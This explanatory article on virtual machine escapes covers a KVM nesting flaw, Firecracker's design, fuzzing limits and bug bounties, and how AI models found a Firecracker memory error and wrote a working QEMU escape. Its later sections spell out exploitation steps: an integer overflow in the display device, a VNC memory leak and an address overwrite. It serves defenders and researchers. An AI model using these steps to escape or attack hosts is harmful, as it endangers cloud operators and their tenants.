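The flaw arose because KVM read a guest's control block twice, which let the guest bypass a check on one bit. That bit determines who responds when a nested guest tries to start another guest. Normally the outer guest must respond, because it is acting as the nested guest's hypervisor. With the bit cleared, KVM handled the request itself and saved the nested guest's settings over those of the outer guest.

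This confusion became dangerous because KVM's developers had changed the code in October 2020 to allocate memory for nesting only when a guest used it. If the outer guest then switched nesting off, KVM freed that memory but restored the wrong settings, which still pointed to it, so the processor kept using the map of register permissions in the freed memory. Only two released kernel versions, 5.10 and 5.11, contained both mistakes, and Wilhelm thought that most real deployments had avoided the problem.

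He thought access to the host's registers was nearly equivalent to running code on the host, but proving it took weeks. He planned to make the processor load false host state when it left the guest. AMD did not document that state's format, and each failed attempt crashed the machine. He spent two weeks on other strategies before he discovered that his processor ignored all but three of the values he supplied.

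He also needed to know where things were in the host's memory, which address randomisation hides. AMD processors can sample running instructions to measure performance, and the samples include real host addresses even when a guest collects them. KVM normally denies guests the registers that control this feature, but the flaw that gave him a way into the host had also opened those registers.

The project took about two months for a specialist who had already found flaws in KVM's nesting code for Intel processors. He worked alone, with remote access to one AMD system, and concluded that a well-financed attacker could do the same. At the time, he knew of no attacks on hypervisors outside competitions.

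The flaw was in the core of the virtualization engine, which Wilhelm described as almost certainly small and well audited. Line counts don't measure how hard it is to emulate a processor feature whose rules the guest can exercise in any order. He recommended treating any machine that hosts untrusted guests as partly untrusted itself, so that an attacker who takes over one host doesn't gain access to others.

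### Firecracker and other smaller monitors

Amazon built Firecracker to run short-lived functions for many customers on the same machines. Its design follows Ormandy's 2007 advice, but Amazon's engineers applied it from the start instead of switching off features in a general-purpose monitor.

According to the 2020 *Firecracker* paper, Firecracker emulates virtio network and disk devices, a serial port, and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU emulated more than 40 devices, including USB, video and audio hardware. Firecracker's keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines of code and its serial port about 250. The engineers also gave guests a virtual disk instead of access to a shared host directory. The guest runs its own file system on that disk, so it cannot attack the host's file system code through file requests.

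The paper puts Firecracker at about 50,000 lines, 96 per cent fewer than QEMU's 1.4 million. This comparison leaves out KVM, which both need and which adds about 120,000 lines. With KVM included, the reduction is smaller:

(1,400,000 + 120,000) ÷ (50,000 + 120,000) ≈ 9

The code that creates and runs the guest is then about nine times smaller, rather than 28 times. Neither figure includes the host's network and storage code.

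Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, a language designed to prevent the memory errors behind Cloudburst and VENOM. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it, and Rust stops a running program before it can write past the end of an array. But a monitor shares memory with a guest that may change it at any moment, and it makes low-level requests to the kernel, so some of its code has to go in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for part of the checking. Wilhelm expected Rust to prevent the large majority of bugs found in older monitors, but not errors of logic or incorrect use of KVM. In 2026 a language model found a memory error in Firecracker despite these protections.

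If an attacker does take over the monitor, the jailer limits what comes next. This separate program prepares a confined environment before the guest starts:

- It gives the monitor a private directory that contains only the files its guest needs.
- It puts the monitor in its own process and network namespaces.
- It removes the monitor's root privileges.
- It installs a filter that allows 24 system calls and restricts their arguments. One of these calls, ioctl, carries many different commands to devices, and the filter permits 30 of them.

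The *Firecracker* paper cites up to 270 system calls for QEMU. Firecracker uses far fewer, so an attacker inside it has far fewer ways to attack the host kernel. The jailer is a second barrier against flaws in device emulation, but it does not protect against a flaw in KVM itself, such as Wilhelm's. Januscape, a 2026 escape, also went through the host kernel.

Firecracker started from the code of crosvm, a monitor that Google wrote in Rust for its ChromeOS laptops. Amazon's engineers deleted more than half of that code, including the USB and graphics devices. Laptop users want these devices, so crosvm kept them. To limit the risk, it can run each emulated device in its own process with its own filter on system calls. An attacker who takes over the display device then doesn't automatically control the disk or the rest of the monitor.

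gVisor, the user-space kernel that Google released in 2018, includes its own network code and can leave the opening of host files to a separate process. This keeps many malformed packets and file requests away from the equivalent host code. The cost is a large amount of new code that has to behave like Linux, and some programs run slowly or fail because it doesn't match Linux exactly.

### What fuzzing finds and what it misses

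Ormandy's tools were early examples of fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of unexpected input and watching for failures. An article from QEMU (2019) describes a fuzzer that turns random data into writes to a virtual device's registers and into structures in guest memory, such as the virtio queues. It saves any input that causes a crash so that a developer can reproduce the failure. One such test showed that a guest could trigger a failed internal check in QEMU's virtio network card.

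Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep an input that reaches something new and make further changes to it. This helps greatly with flaws that need several correct steps. Suppose that a flaw appears only after three particular values in a row, each one of 65,536 possibilities. Blind guessing would take on average:

65,536³ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ attempts

A fuzzer that must guess three 16-bit values at once needs about 65,536³ attempts, which takes nearly 900 years at 10,000 attempts a second. If each correct value leads to new code, the fuzzer can keep it and search for the next, so finding all three takes about 3 × 65,536 attempts, or 20 seconds.

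The improvement disappears when a correct step doesn't reach new code. A device may run the same lines for every command and change only a stored number, such as VENOM's counter. The fuzzer then gets no signal that one input is closer to a flaw than another. This makes long sequences of valid steps hard to find, as does the fact that one random change near the start can make the device reject everything after it.

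VDF, a fuzzer from 2017, partly avoided the problem by recording how ordinary guests used a device and altering the recordings. It ran over two billion tests on eighteen of QEMU's devices and produced 1,014 inputs that made six of them crash or hang. More than 80 per cent of these inputs appeared on the first day. But VDF reached only about 62 per cent of the branches in the devices' code on average, so a long period without new crashes or hangs was not evidence that the rest of the code was free of bugs.

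*HYPER-CUBE* (2020) points out that VDF could reach only device registers, and that iofuzz was more limited still. Neither tested the structures in guest memory from which a device fetches its data. On a standard virtual machine in Google's cloud, the disk, the network card and the two other devices on the main PCI bus all depend on such structures. The paper presents a fuzzer that can also test these structures.

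Even an input that triggers a flaw may produce no visible failure. If a shared folder opens the wrong file, nothing crashes, so a crash detector misses the error. Developers can build the kernel with a memory checker that reports illegal reads and writes, but it checks only those made by the kernel's own instructions. In Wilhelm's case, the processor itself was reading the released memory, and the mistake also required two guest processors to act at nearly the same moment. He found it by reading the code. *NecoFuzz* (2025) presented a fuzzer designed for nested virtualization.

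Testers can detect some errors only if they know the correct result. In 2015 researchers adapted Intel's tools for checking physical processors to compare KVM's virtual processors with the specification. They confirmed 117 bugs, about 5 per cent of which had serious consequences, including security vulnerabilities. Ordinary fuzzing could have missed the bugs that gave a wrong result without crashing.

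### A price for an escape

Google's kvmCTF program pays for flaws that fuzzers and reviewers have missed. Under its 2024 launch rules, a participant reserves time on a guest that Google runs on a physical machine and tries to attack the host from inside the guest. The attack must use a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to those who could fix it, in the KVM part of the host kernel. Flaws in QEMU don't count. The participant proves success by obtaining a secret value called a flag. For some of the lesser rewards, Google offers a host with the kernel's memory checker switched on, and the participant only has to trigger a report from the checker.

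The $250,000 reward for a full escape shows how much Google was prepared to pay for one. It is not a measurement of how much an escape costs to produce. Wilhelm needed about two months, and if such a project costs $50,000, a participant breaks even with a one-in-five chance of success:

0.2 × $250,000 = $50,000

The reward therefore has to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a high reward may reflect uncertain success more than long hours of work. An unclaimed reward could mean that KVM has few exploitable flaws, that few capable people have looked, or that someone found a flaw and sold it elsewhere. Because the rules cover only KVM, the reward doesn't indicate how hard it is to escape through an emulated device or the host's network code.

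The price also stays the same when the work becomes easier. If a tool cut the work from two months to two days at the same daily cost, an attempt would cost about $1,700, and a participant could break even by succeeding in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts.

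## Late 2024 to April 2026: a model finds a memory error in a memory-safe monitor

Language models began to take over parts of this work in late 2024, starting with software unrelated to virtual machines. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, a bug-hunting agent from its Project Zero and DeepMind teams, had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a small database used in most phones and web browsers. An agent is a language model that can run tools such as a debugger and use the results to choose its next step.

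Google's researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers had not fixed. One function expected an ordinary column number but could receive −1. It used this value as an array index, so it wrote to memory before the array's start. SQLite's developers fixed the error on the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, and it did not find the error.

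DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, tested automated bug-finding on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams competed in the final in August 2025, with systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, and also found 18 that nobody had planted. Because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted, they could count the ones the systems missed, which is impossible in a search for unknown flaws.

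Researchers had also begun to use models on virtual machine monitors by then. The security company Cyera used a model to help find CVE-2025-53024, a flaw in Oracle's VirtualBox that Oracle fixed in July 2025. Generic requests to find vulnerabilities had failed, and the model became useful only when people who knew where to look gave it more specific direction. Nine months later, Anthropic reported finding a flaw in a monitor with a very generic prompt.

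### One agent for each file

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software before others had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, describes how Anthropic's researchers had spent the previous weeks using the model to search for software flaws.

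The researchers put each program and its source code in a container with no internet connection. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that interprets raw data from a network might get a 5. In a monitor, the code that reads a guest's queues would rank high because it interprets raw data from the guest.

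The researchers then started a separate agent for each file, beginning with the highest-rated ones. This let them run many copies at once without all of them reporting the same bug. The prompt was a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." An agent typically read the code, guessed at a possible flaw and ran the program to test the guess. It could add debugging code and repeat these steps as often as it needed. It finished by reporting either no bug or a bug with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it.

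Another copy of the model judged whether the bug in each report was real and interesting. This step was meant to remove reports that were technically correct but affected almost nobody. It can miss false reports, because both copies are the same model and may make the same mistake.

Memory errors can be checked more reliably. A tool called Address Sanitizer adds tests that stop a program at an illegal read or write, so the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them turned out to be real. Carlini and colleagues give this reliability as one reason for concentrating on memory errors.

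### What the search cost, and what it found that fuzzers had missed

One of the targets was OpenBSD, whose founder had mocked the idea that virtualization layers would be free of security holes. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of the search includes all thousand runs.

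Carlini and colleagues gave no separate figure for the monitor they tested. For comparison, the calculation about Google's rewards assumed that two months of a specialist's time cost $50,000. The $50,000 also had to cover writing a working exploit, which usually takes much more effort than finding a flaw.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, helps explain why reading code can succeed where fuzzing fails. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of pixels. Each table entry can hold a number no higher than 65,535, which FFmpeg uses to mean that no slice owns the block. The slice counter has no such limit. If a frame contains 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one has the number that means "no owner". The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as part of this slice, and so writes out of bounds.

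As with VENOM's counter, coverage does little to help a fuzzer here, because the thousandth slice runs the same code as the tenth. But a reader who notices that the slice counter and the table have different sizes can work out how many slices trigger the error. The flaw had been exploitable in principle since 2010, in one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. Carlini and colleagues still thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

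### The flaw in the unnamed monitor

Mythos Preview also found a memory error in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The error let a hostile guest write out of bounds in the memory of the monitor's process on the host. Carlini and colleagues did not name the monitor because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. They said that an attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the monitor and might conceivably use it as part of a longer attack. The model could not produce a working exploit.

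By the usual definition, then, the model did not escape from the guest. It found what may be the first component of an escape.

The same model did build working exploits for other software. It found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, an operating system, and wrote an attack that gave an outsider full control of the machine, with no human help after the first request. Two common defences were missing. FreeBSD does not randomise the address at which its kernel loads, so the model could locate the code it needed without first leaking a memory address. The compiler also had not added its usual check for damage to the affected part of memory.

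The model also found many out-of-bounds writes in the Linux kernel, which has more of these defences. An attacker could trigger a number of them over a network, but the model could not exploit any of them that way, even after several thousand scans. When it started as an ordinary user with a program already running on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws, often using one to read memory and another to write to it.

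An attacker inside a guest falls between these two positions. Unlike a local user, the attacker can't run programs on the host or make system calls to the host's kernel. But they can send many kinds of request to emulated devices and watch how they respond, which gives them more ways to probe the target than most network attackers have. So neither set of Linux results predicts how the model would do against a monitor.

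Anthropic's models had quickly become better at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Both models attacked a version without the browser's sandbox, so these numbers do not measure full attacks on Firefox. Still, the improvement makes it risky to treat one failed attempt on a monitor as a lasting limit. Carlini and colleagues warned that models weaken defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, since a model can repeat tedious steps quickly and at scale.

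### Why a monitor needs "unsafe" code

A program written in Rust, a memory-safe language, can still have a memory error because Rust's checks work only when the compiler knows what an address refers to.

A monitor constantly handles addresses that the guest supplies. When a guest's driver gives the starting address of a queue, the monitor has to convert it into a location in its own process and read from it. The compiler cannot verify that the address is valid, so this kind of operation has to go in an "unsafe" block.

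Java and Python have the same problem as Rust, since they also have ways to work with raw memory. Carlini and colleagues consider such operations unavoidable in a monitor because the hardware works with raw addresses.

The ordinary code in such a program therefore cannot cause an out-of-bounds write or a use-after-free, as long as every unsafe block behaves correctly for any values that the surrounding code can give it. A reviewer looking for one of these errors in Rust can begin with the unsafe blocks and work outwards, whereas in C nearly any line that handles an address could be responsible.

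Someone must also check by hand any code outside those blocks that can affect the assumptions they rely on, and this may be much more code than the few lines marked unsafe. For example, an unsafe block may rely on a length that ordinary code checked earlier. If other ordinary code later changes the length, the block can write to the wrong place even though the block itself hasn't changed. The compiler reports no error, because changing a number is not a memory operation.

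Rust still limits the damage from many other mistakes by turning potential escapes into crashes of the monitor, but it can't do so for an error that passes through an unsafe block.

### CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disclosed a flaw in Firecracker and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an out-of-bounds write in the virtio PCI transport could allow a user with root in the guest to crash the monitor or potentially run code on the host.

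A transport is how a guest finds and configures a virtio device. Firecracker's default transport uses a simple set of registers at fixed memory addresses. Its PCI transport, which imitates the bus that connects cards in an ordinary computer, can increase throughput and reduce delays. Like vhost-net, it speeds up a guest's devices by giving the guest more host code to interact with.

Before using a device, a guest's driver writes to the configuration registers to set the size and location of each queue. It then activates the device, and the monitor relies on those settings from then on. In the affected versions, a guest could still change them after activation. Anthropic (2026) specifies, in its public ledger of flaws its models have found, that the guest could change the queue size.

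Invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose that a monitor activates a queue with 256 entries of 8 bytes and checks that the whole queue lies in memory it may use. The guest then changes the size to 1,024:

checked: 256 × 8 = 2,048 bytes
in use: 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 bytes

The monitor now treats 6,144 bytes it never checked as safe to write. Some or all of them may still belong to the guest, which can already write there. The write threatens the host if it goes past the guest's memory into the rest of the monitor's process. The check was correct when the monitor made it but no longer applied to the queue in use, much as in Wilhelm's KVM flaw.

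GCVE (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities, records division by zero as a second type of error for the same flaw. The likely explanation is that queues are circular, so a monitor can find the next position by dividing a running count by the queue's size and taking the remainder. This is impossible if the guest has set the size to zero. Rust stops a program that divides by zero, so this error would only crash the monitor. The out-of-bounds write could do more than that because it had to pass through unsafe code somewhere.

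QEMU, which is written in C, had a similar flaw. According to QEMU's *virtio*, a note attached to a fix for CVE-2026-50626, QEMU allocated memory for a queue's default number of entries but then accepted a larger number from the guest. When one optional feature was on, the guest could make QEMU read and write past the end of that memory. Using a memory-safe language for the other monitor had not removed this type of mistake, since in both monitors the error began with a number that the guest should not have been able to choose.

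The Firecracker flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. It exposed only hosts where an administrator had started Firecracker with the option --enable-pci, because the default transport did not contain the error. To run code on the host, an attacker needed further conditions, and AWS gives a custom guest kernel and particular snapshot configurations as examples. A snapshot is a saved copy of a guest's memory and devices from which a monitor can restart the guest.

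Some of these conditions protect better than others. The operator controls the PCI option, and leaving it off removes the problem. The need for a custom kernel may not stop an attacker, since a customer with root can often change the guest's kernel unless the provider prevents it. An attacker who met all the conditions and took over the monitor would then face Firecracker's jailer.

AWS said the flaw affected none of its services. The notice still mattered to other companies because Firecracker is open source, so anyone can run it or build a product from it. AWS asked maintainers of modified versions to add the fix themselves.

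The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. Without the formula's reduction for attacks that require high privileges, the score would have been 8.1. That reduction makes sense for an office computer, where few people have root, but less sense in a cloud, where an attacker can rent a guest and have root in it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation when it reviewed the flaw on 8 April.

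### Whether the two reports describe one bug

The two announcements resemble each other closely enough to suggest that Firecracker was the unnamed monitor:

| | Anthropic's unnamed monitor | Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of publication | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Language | memory-safe, not named | Rust |
| Error | out-of-bounds write into the monitor's process | out-of-bounds write in the virtio PCI transport |
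| Crash | easy to cause | possible with root in the guest |
| Code on the host | no working exploit from the model | possible under further conditions |
| State of repair | not fixed | fixed in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |

The last row is the only apparent conflict. Anthropic may have written its account before AWS released the fix, in which case both statements could be true of the same bug. But other production monitors, including Google's crosvm, also use Rust, and Anthropic could have found a similar flaw in one of them.

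To settle such questions, Anthropic published in April a hash of its demonstration of the monitor flaw. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and nobody can recover the file from it. If Anthropic later publishes the file, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that Anthropic had the same file in April. Anthropic promised to publish the file for each flaw within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the developers. If it had reported the monitor flaw by 7 April, that period ended by 20 August.

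Firecracker was probably the unnamed monitor, but this is an inference that no source confirms. Anthropic's account still did not name the monitor in July 2026. The ledger of 2 November lists CVE-2026-5747 among the Firecracker findings but does not connect it with the April announcement. Comparing the April hash with those in the ledger doesn't help, because they would differ even if they concerned the same bug. The April hash covers a demonstration, while Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash in the ledger covers a structured description of a finding. Anthropic also computed the ledger hashes with a longer version of the hash function.

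### How well Anthropic supported its claims

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, objected that Anthropic's announcement gave no rates of false positives, which are reports of flaws that aren't real, and no comparison with existing tools. Without a false-positive rate, a reader can't tell whether a model that reports thousands of flaws has saved developers work or created more of it. Anthropic had claimed thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but developers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws, so outsiders could check very few of them. The published hashes didn't help with this because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, a hash proves only that a file existed at a certain time, not what it contains.

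Carlini and colleagues had offered some evidence of the reports' quality. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand, agreeing exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them and differing by at most one level in 98 per cent. This suggests that most of these reports described real problems, since a contractor who thought a bug imaginary would probably not have given it a similar rating. But these figures measure agreement about severity, and would give a false-positive rate only if the 198 included every report the contractors had rejected, which Carlini and colleagues did not specify. The reports had also passed the model's own second check, and Anthropic sent the most severe ones for review first.

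Anthropic answered the objection more directly in the ledger, which was online by 22 May 2026, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009:

6,009 ÷ 6,376 ≈ 94.2 per cent

About one reviewed finding in seventeen was therefore a false positive. That rate is low, but a maintainer might find the results somewhat less useful than it suggests. The findings counted as valid include bugs that someone else had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code.

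The firms had reviewed about a sixth of the models' 37,966 candidates, starting with the critical and high-severity ones. This wasn't a random sample, so the remaining candidates could contain a larger share of mistakes. The rate also covers all the Claude models that Anthropic used and hundreds of different programs, so the rate for Mythos Preview on monitors may be different.

The severity of the flaws remained open to dispute. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck during the ledger's first weeks, Garrity complained that Anthropic published ratings without the measurements behind them, so readers could see that a firm had disagreed with the model but not why. Garrity also noticed that maintainers appeared to have fixed several flaws before Anthropic reported them, which may mean that other people had found them independently.

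The November ledger at least shows where the disagreements are. Across 1,868 findings the firms agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 88 per cent, almost the same as in April. The average conceals a large difference between the levels:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
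| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

When Claude called a flaw critical, the firms agreed a little more than half the time, and when they disagreed, they usually lowered the rating to high. Overall agreement was good mainly because most of the findings were rated high, and the firms agreed with nearly all of those ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues had used the 89 per cent figure to project that the remaining findings included over a thousand critical flaws. The later results suggest that this projection was too high, but they support the broader claim that the models had found many serious flaws. Anthropic says the firms gave lower ratings because they knew each project's own rules for judging severity and the model did not.

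Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools is harder to answer from what Anthropic published, because the company mostly compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. In one test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes important software. Mythos Preview gained full control of a program's execution in ten projects, and the two older models did so in none.

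Fuzzers had already tested these projects for a long time, so they had probably missed any flaw the model found there. This is evidence that the model adds something, but it does not show how many flaws a fuzzer would catch that the model misses, or what developers could have found by spending the same money on more fuzzing or on human reviewers. A fair trial would give each method the same code and budget and count what each one found. Google's 150 hours of fuzzing on SQLite came closer to such a trial, but Google chose the target because its model had already found the flaw, so the comparison could not have favored fuzzing.

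## April 2026: a model turns a QEMU flaw into a working escape

Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw it found in the memory-safe monitor into a working escape. On 28 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic reported this, the security company Calif published a working escape from QEMU that one of Anthropic's Claude models had written. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a program of about 1,500 lines that runs inside a guest and opens the Calculator app on the host. Researchers often open Calculator as a harmless way to show that they could have run other commands.

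Calif targeted UTM, an app that lets Mac users run Windows or Linux in a virtual machine. UTM comes with its own copy of QEMU, and Calif's researchers noticed that this copy, version 10.0.2, was out of date. They asked Claude to look for a way to escape it. Claude used a flaw in QEMU's virtio display device, which emulates a graphics card.

### 512 bytes for a billion pixels

To display something, a guest first asks the display device to create an image of a certain width and height. QEMU then calculates how much memory the image needs. With 32 bits per pixel, it multiplies the width by 32 to get the number of bits in a row, rounds up if necessary, converts the result to bytes and multiplies by the height.

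QEMU did this arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, which have only 4,294,967,296 possible values. If a result is too large, the processor keeps the remainder after dividing by that number, much as a car's mileage counter starts again from zero. In Calif's example, the guest asks for an image 1,073,741,825 pixels wide and 128 pixels high:

true bits per row: 1,073,741,825 × 32 = 34,359,738,400
remainder kept: 34,359,738,400 − (8 × 4,294,967,296) = 32
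bytes per row: 32 ÷ 8 = 4
memory set aside: 4 × 128 = 512 bytes

The image needs about 550 gigabytes, but QEMU allocated only 512 bytes, enough for one pixel in each row. It still recorded the width that the guest had requested. When the guest later asked to copy pixels into the image, QEMU checked their position against this recorded width, so a position a billion pixels along a row passed. The guest could therefore write data of its choice up to about 4 gigabytes past the end of the allocated memory.

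QEMU took a single number from the guest and used a wrapped version of it to allocate memory, but used the original to check requests. The guest never changed the number, whereas in the Firecracker flaw a guest changed a size after the monitor had checked it. Lureau (2026), in *[PATCH 1/2] virtio-gpu*, fixes the QEMU flaw with a short patch that does the calculation with 64-bit numbers and refuses any image whose size would not fit in 32 bits.

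### How an old mistake became dangerous

QEMU uses a library called pixman to handle images, and until 2023 pixman also allocated the memory for them. Pixman calculated the size itself and did not create the image if the calculation overflowed. QEMU repeated the calculation only to track how much memory a guest's images were using. The programmer who wrote QEMU's version copied pixman's formula without the overflow check and explained in a comment that pixman would fail in that case anyway. This was true at the time, and QEMU did not use its own result to allocate memory.

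In June 2023, Marc-André Lureau, a QEMU developer at Red Hat, changed the device so that QEMU on a Windows host could share an image with another process. This required QEMU to allocate the memory and pass its address to pixman. But pixman relies on callers to check the size of the memory they supply. The old formula now determined how much memory QEMU allocated, and no code checked the result. In *virtio-gpu/win32*, his description of the change, Lureau (2023) noted that a caller who supplies the memory must also supply the length of each row, but he did not mention the lost check.

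The 2023 change that Ryan A. blames affected only Windows hosts. On Linux and macOS, pixman still allocated the memory and checked the size. Lureau (2024), in *[PULL 17/20] virtio-gpu*, extended the new method to those systems in October 2024, and another developer reviewed the extension. Calif's demonstrations ran on macOS and Linux, so they also depended on this later change.

A reviewer normally sees the lines that a change adds or removes, plus a few unchanged lines around them. In both of these changes, the surrounding lines included the last line of the faulty formula, but not the comment a few lines higher explaining why the code omitted the check. A reviewer could confirm that the new code allocated and released memory properly and still miss the problem. To notice it, they would have had to ask what pixman had previously done for QEMU and which older code relied on it.

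Reviewing each change separately works badly when the safety of one piece of code depends on the behaviour of another. The original programmer saved a few lines by relying on pixman's behaviour, but nothing in the code enforced that assumption. An explicit check beside the formula would have prevented the flaw, although it would have been redundant for years before then.

The first repair also left a similar overflow in an optional program in QEMU's source that emulates the graphics card in its own process. Lureau (2026), in *[PATCH] vhost-user-gpu*, fixed that overflow four months later, in July 2026. An image 65,537 pixels wide and equally high needs about 17 gigabytes, but the program calculated 524,292 bytes. A few days later, Lureau (2026), in *[PATCH] hw/display/virtio-gpu*, fixed another mismatch in the original device, which had let a guest combine a large width with very short rows.

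### From a write to an escape

An attacker with only this out-of-bounds write could easily crash the monitor. To take it over despite address randomisation, they would also need a way to read memory. Many flaws are never exploited beyond a crash, and developers may then record them as crashes.

In March 2026, OtterSec's *From virtio-snd 0-Day to Hypervisor Escape* (2026) described a flaw in QEMU's emulated sound device that let a guest write past the end of a memory area but not choose what it wrote. Developers often dismiss such flaws as crashes, but OtterSec's researchers built a reliable escape from this one. A flaw may be labeled "only a crash" because nobody has spent long enough trying to exploit it.

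Claude obtained the missing read by combining three parts of QEMU that have little to do with each other:

- The display device lets a guest choose which part of an image to show on the screen. It checked this choice against the same wrong width, so the "screen" could lie in unrelated memory of the monitor.
- QEMU's VNC server lets people view a guest's screen from another computer, by sending them the screen's contents.
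- QEMU's user-mode network gives a guest a simple network connection, through which it can also reach services on its own host.

The guest connected to the VNC server as a viewer and received parts of the monitor's memory as pixels. Only the display device had a bug. The VNC server and the network worked as designed, so searching either for bugs would not have revealed the leak.

Ryan A. compared this method with three earlier QEMU escapes and believes that nobody had published it before. The general idea was older. In the Cloudburst exploit, the guest could read the monitor's memory directly from its own screen, whereas Claude had to find a way to get the pixels back to the guest. The same route may be useful with other flaws. In July, Saini (2026) reported in *virtio-gpu* a separate error in the display device that made the VNC server send host memory to a viewer, but only when an optional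 feature was switched on.

Once Claude could read memory, the rest of the exploit followed a pattern that Ryan A. calls "fairly textbook". Claude located code already on the host, then overwrote an address so that QEMU would call that code.

The model also adapted the exploit to other systems. It wrote a version for Linux hosts with ARM processors, and another for UTM after the researchers told it that the original crashed there. On macOS, the memory it first planned to overwrite was read-only, so it chose a different location. The exploit could only write forwards from the 512-byte area, and address randomisation sometimes put the target before that area, so the model prepared an alternative target for those cases.

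### What a dozen prompts contained

According to Ryan A., the researchers typed a dozen one-line requests in all. In one of the first, they asked for flaws that QEMU's developers had fixed since UTM's version and that might allow an escape. In another, they asked for a new escape that would work on a Mac. When the model had a way to write memory but no way to read it, they asked it to look into turning the write into a read, working only from the guest and without changing QEMU. Ryan A. says no prompt pointed to the answer.

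Calif's researchers wrote short prompts, but they had experience with exploits. They chose a product with an outdated copy of QEMU, knew that the write would be little use without a read, and ruled out solutions that would work only on a modified monitor. They had to supply the goals, and the model worked out the methods. Knowing the right goals still takes some training, but much less than Wilhelm needed for his KVM exploit.

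A direct comparison with Wilhelm's two months isn't possible, because Ryan A. doesn't report the time, the cost, or how many other attempts failed. Wilhelm also attacked KVM, which gives a guest far fewer features to combine than QEMU does.

This difference may also help explain why Mythos Preview failed three weeks earlier. A small monitor leaves an attacker fewer ordinary features to use in building the rest of an exploit. If the unnamed monitor was Firecracker, it had no emulated display and no VNC server that could send memory back to the guest. Ryan A. calls the model only "Claude", so Calif's success does not show that its model was better.

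### Which hosts the exploit could reach

The exploit works only if the guest can reach a VNC server, and VNC is off by default in UTM. UTM also normally runs guests with Apple's virtualization software, so QEMU is involved only if the user chooses emulation. An ordinary UTM user was therefore at little risk from this exploit. The original version of Calif's report, *MAD Bugs*, mentioned the VNC setting but not the need for emulation. Ryan A. added a note on impact after readers questioned how serious the escape was.

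Servers are a more worrying case. Ryan A. says that most systems that run QEMU without a physical screen turn on VNC by default, including the management tools Proxmox, libvirt and OpenStack. But the demonstrated method also used QEMU's user-mode network. When a host connects its guests through a TAP device instead, a guest can reach the VNC server only if the host's network settings allow it. Calif's published versions of the exploit ran only on ARM processors, while many servers use x86. The flaw may well be exploitable on such servers, but Calif did not demonstrate an attack on one.

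### Found afresh or copied from the fix

A researcher known as Xiaobye, of the security company DEVCORE, had found the flaw before Claude exploited it. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and reports them to developers, had already reported this one. Zero Day Initiative's *QEMU calc_image_hostmem Integer Overflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) gives the date of that report.

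| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | QEMU begins to allocate display images itself on Windows hosts |
| October 2024 | QEMU does the same on Linux and macOS hosts |
| 15 October 2025 | Zero Day Initiative reports the flaw to QEMU's developers |
| 11 March 2026 | Lureau posts the fix on a public mailing list |
| 21 April 2026 | QEMU 11.0.0 includes the fix |
| 28 April 2026 | Calif publishes the escape |

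The fix was therefore already public when Calif published its exploit. Claude may have found the fix and worked backwards to the flaw, as suggested in one of the prompts. Or it may have noticed the overflow independently while reading the display code. Ryan A. could not tell from the session record which had happened.

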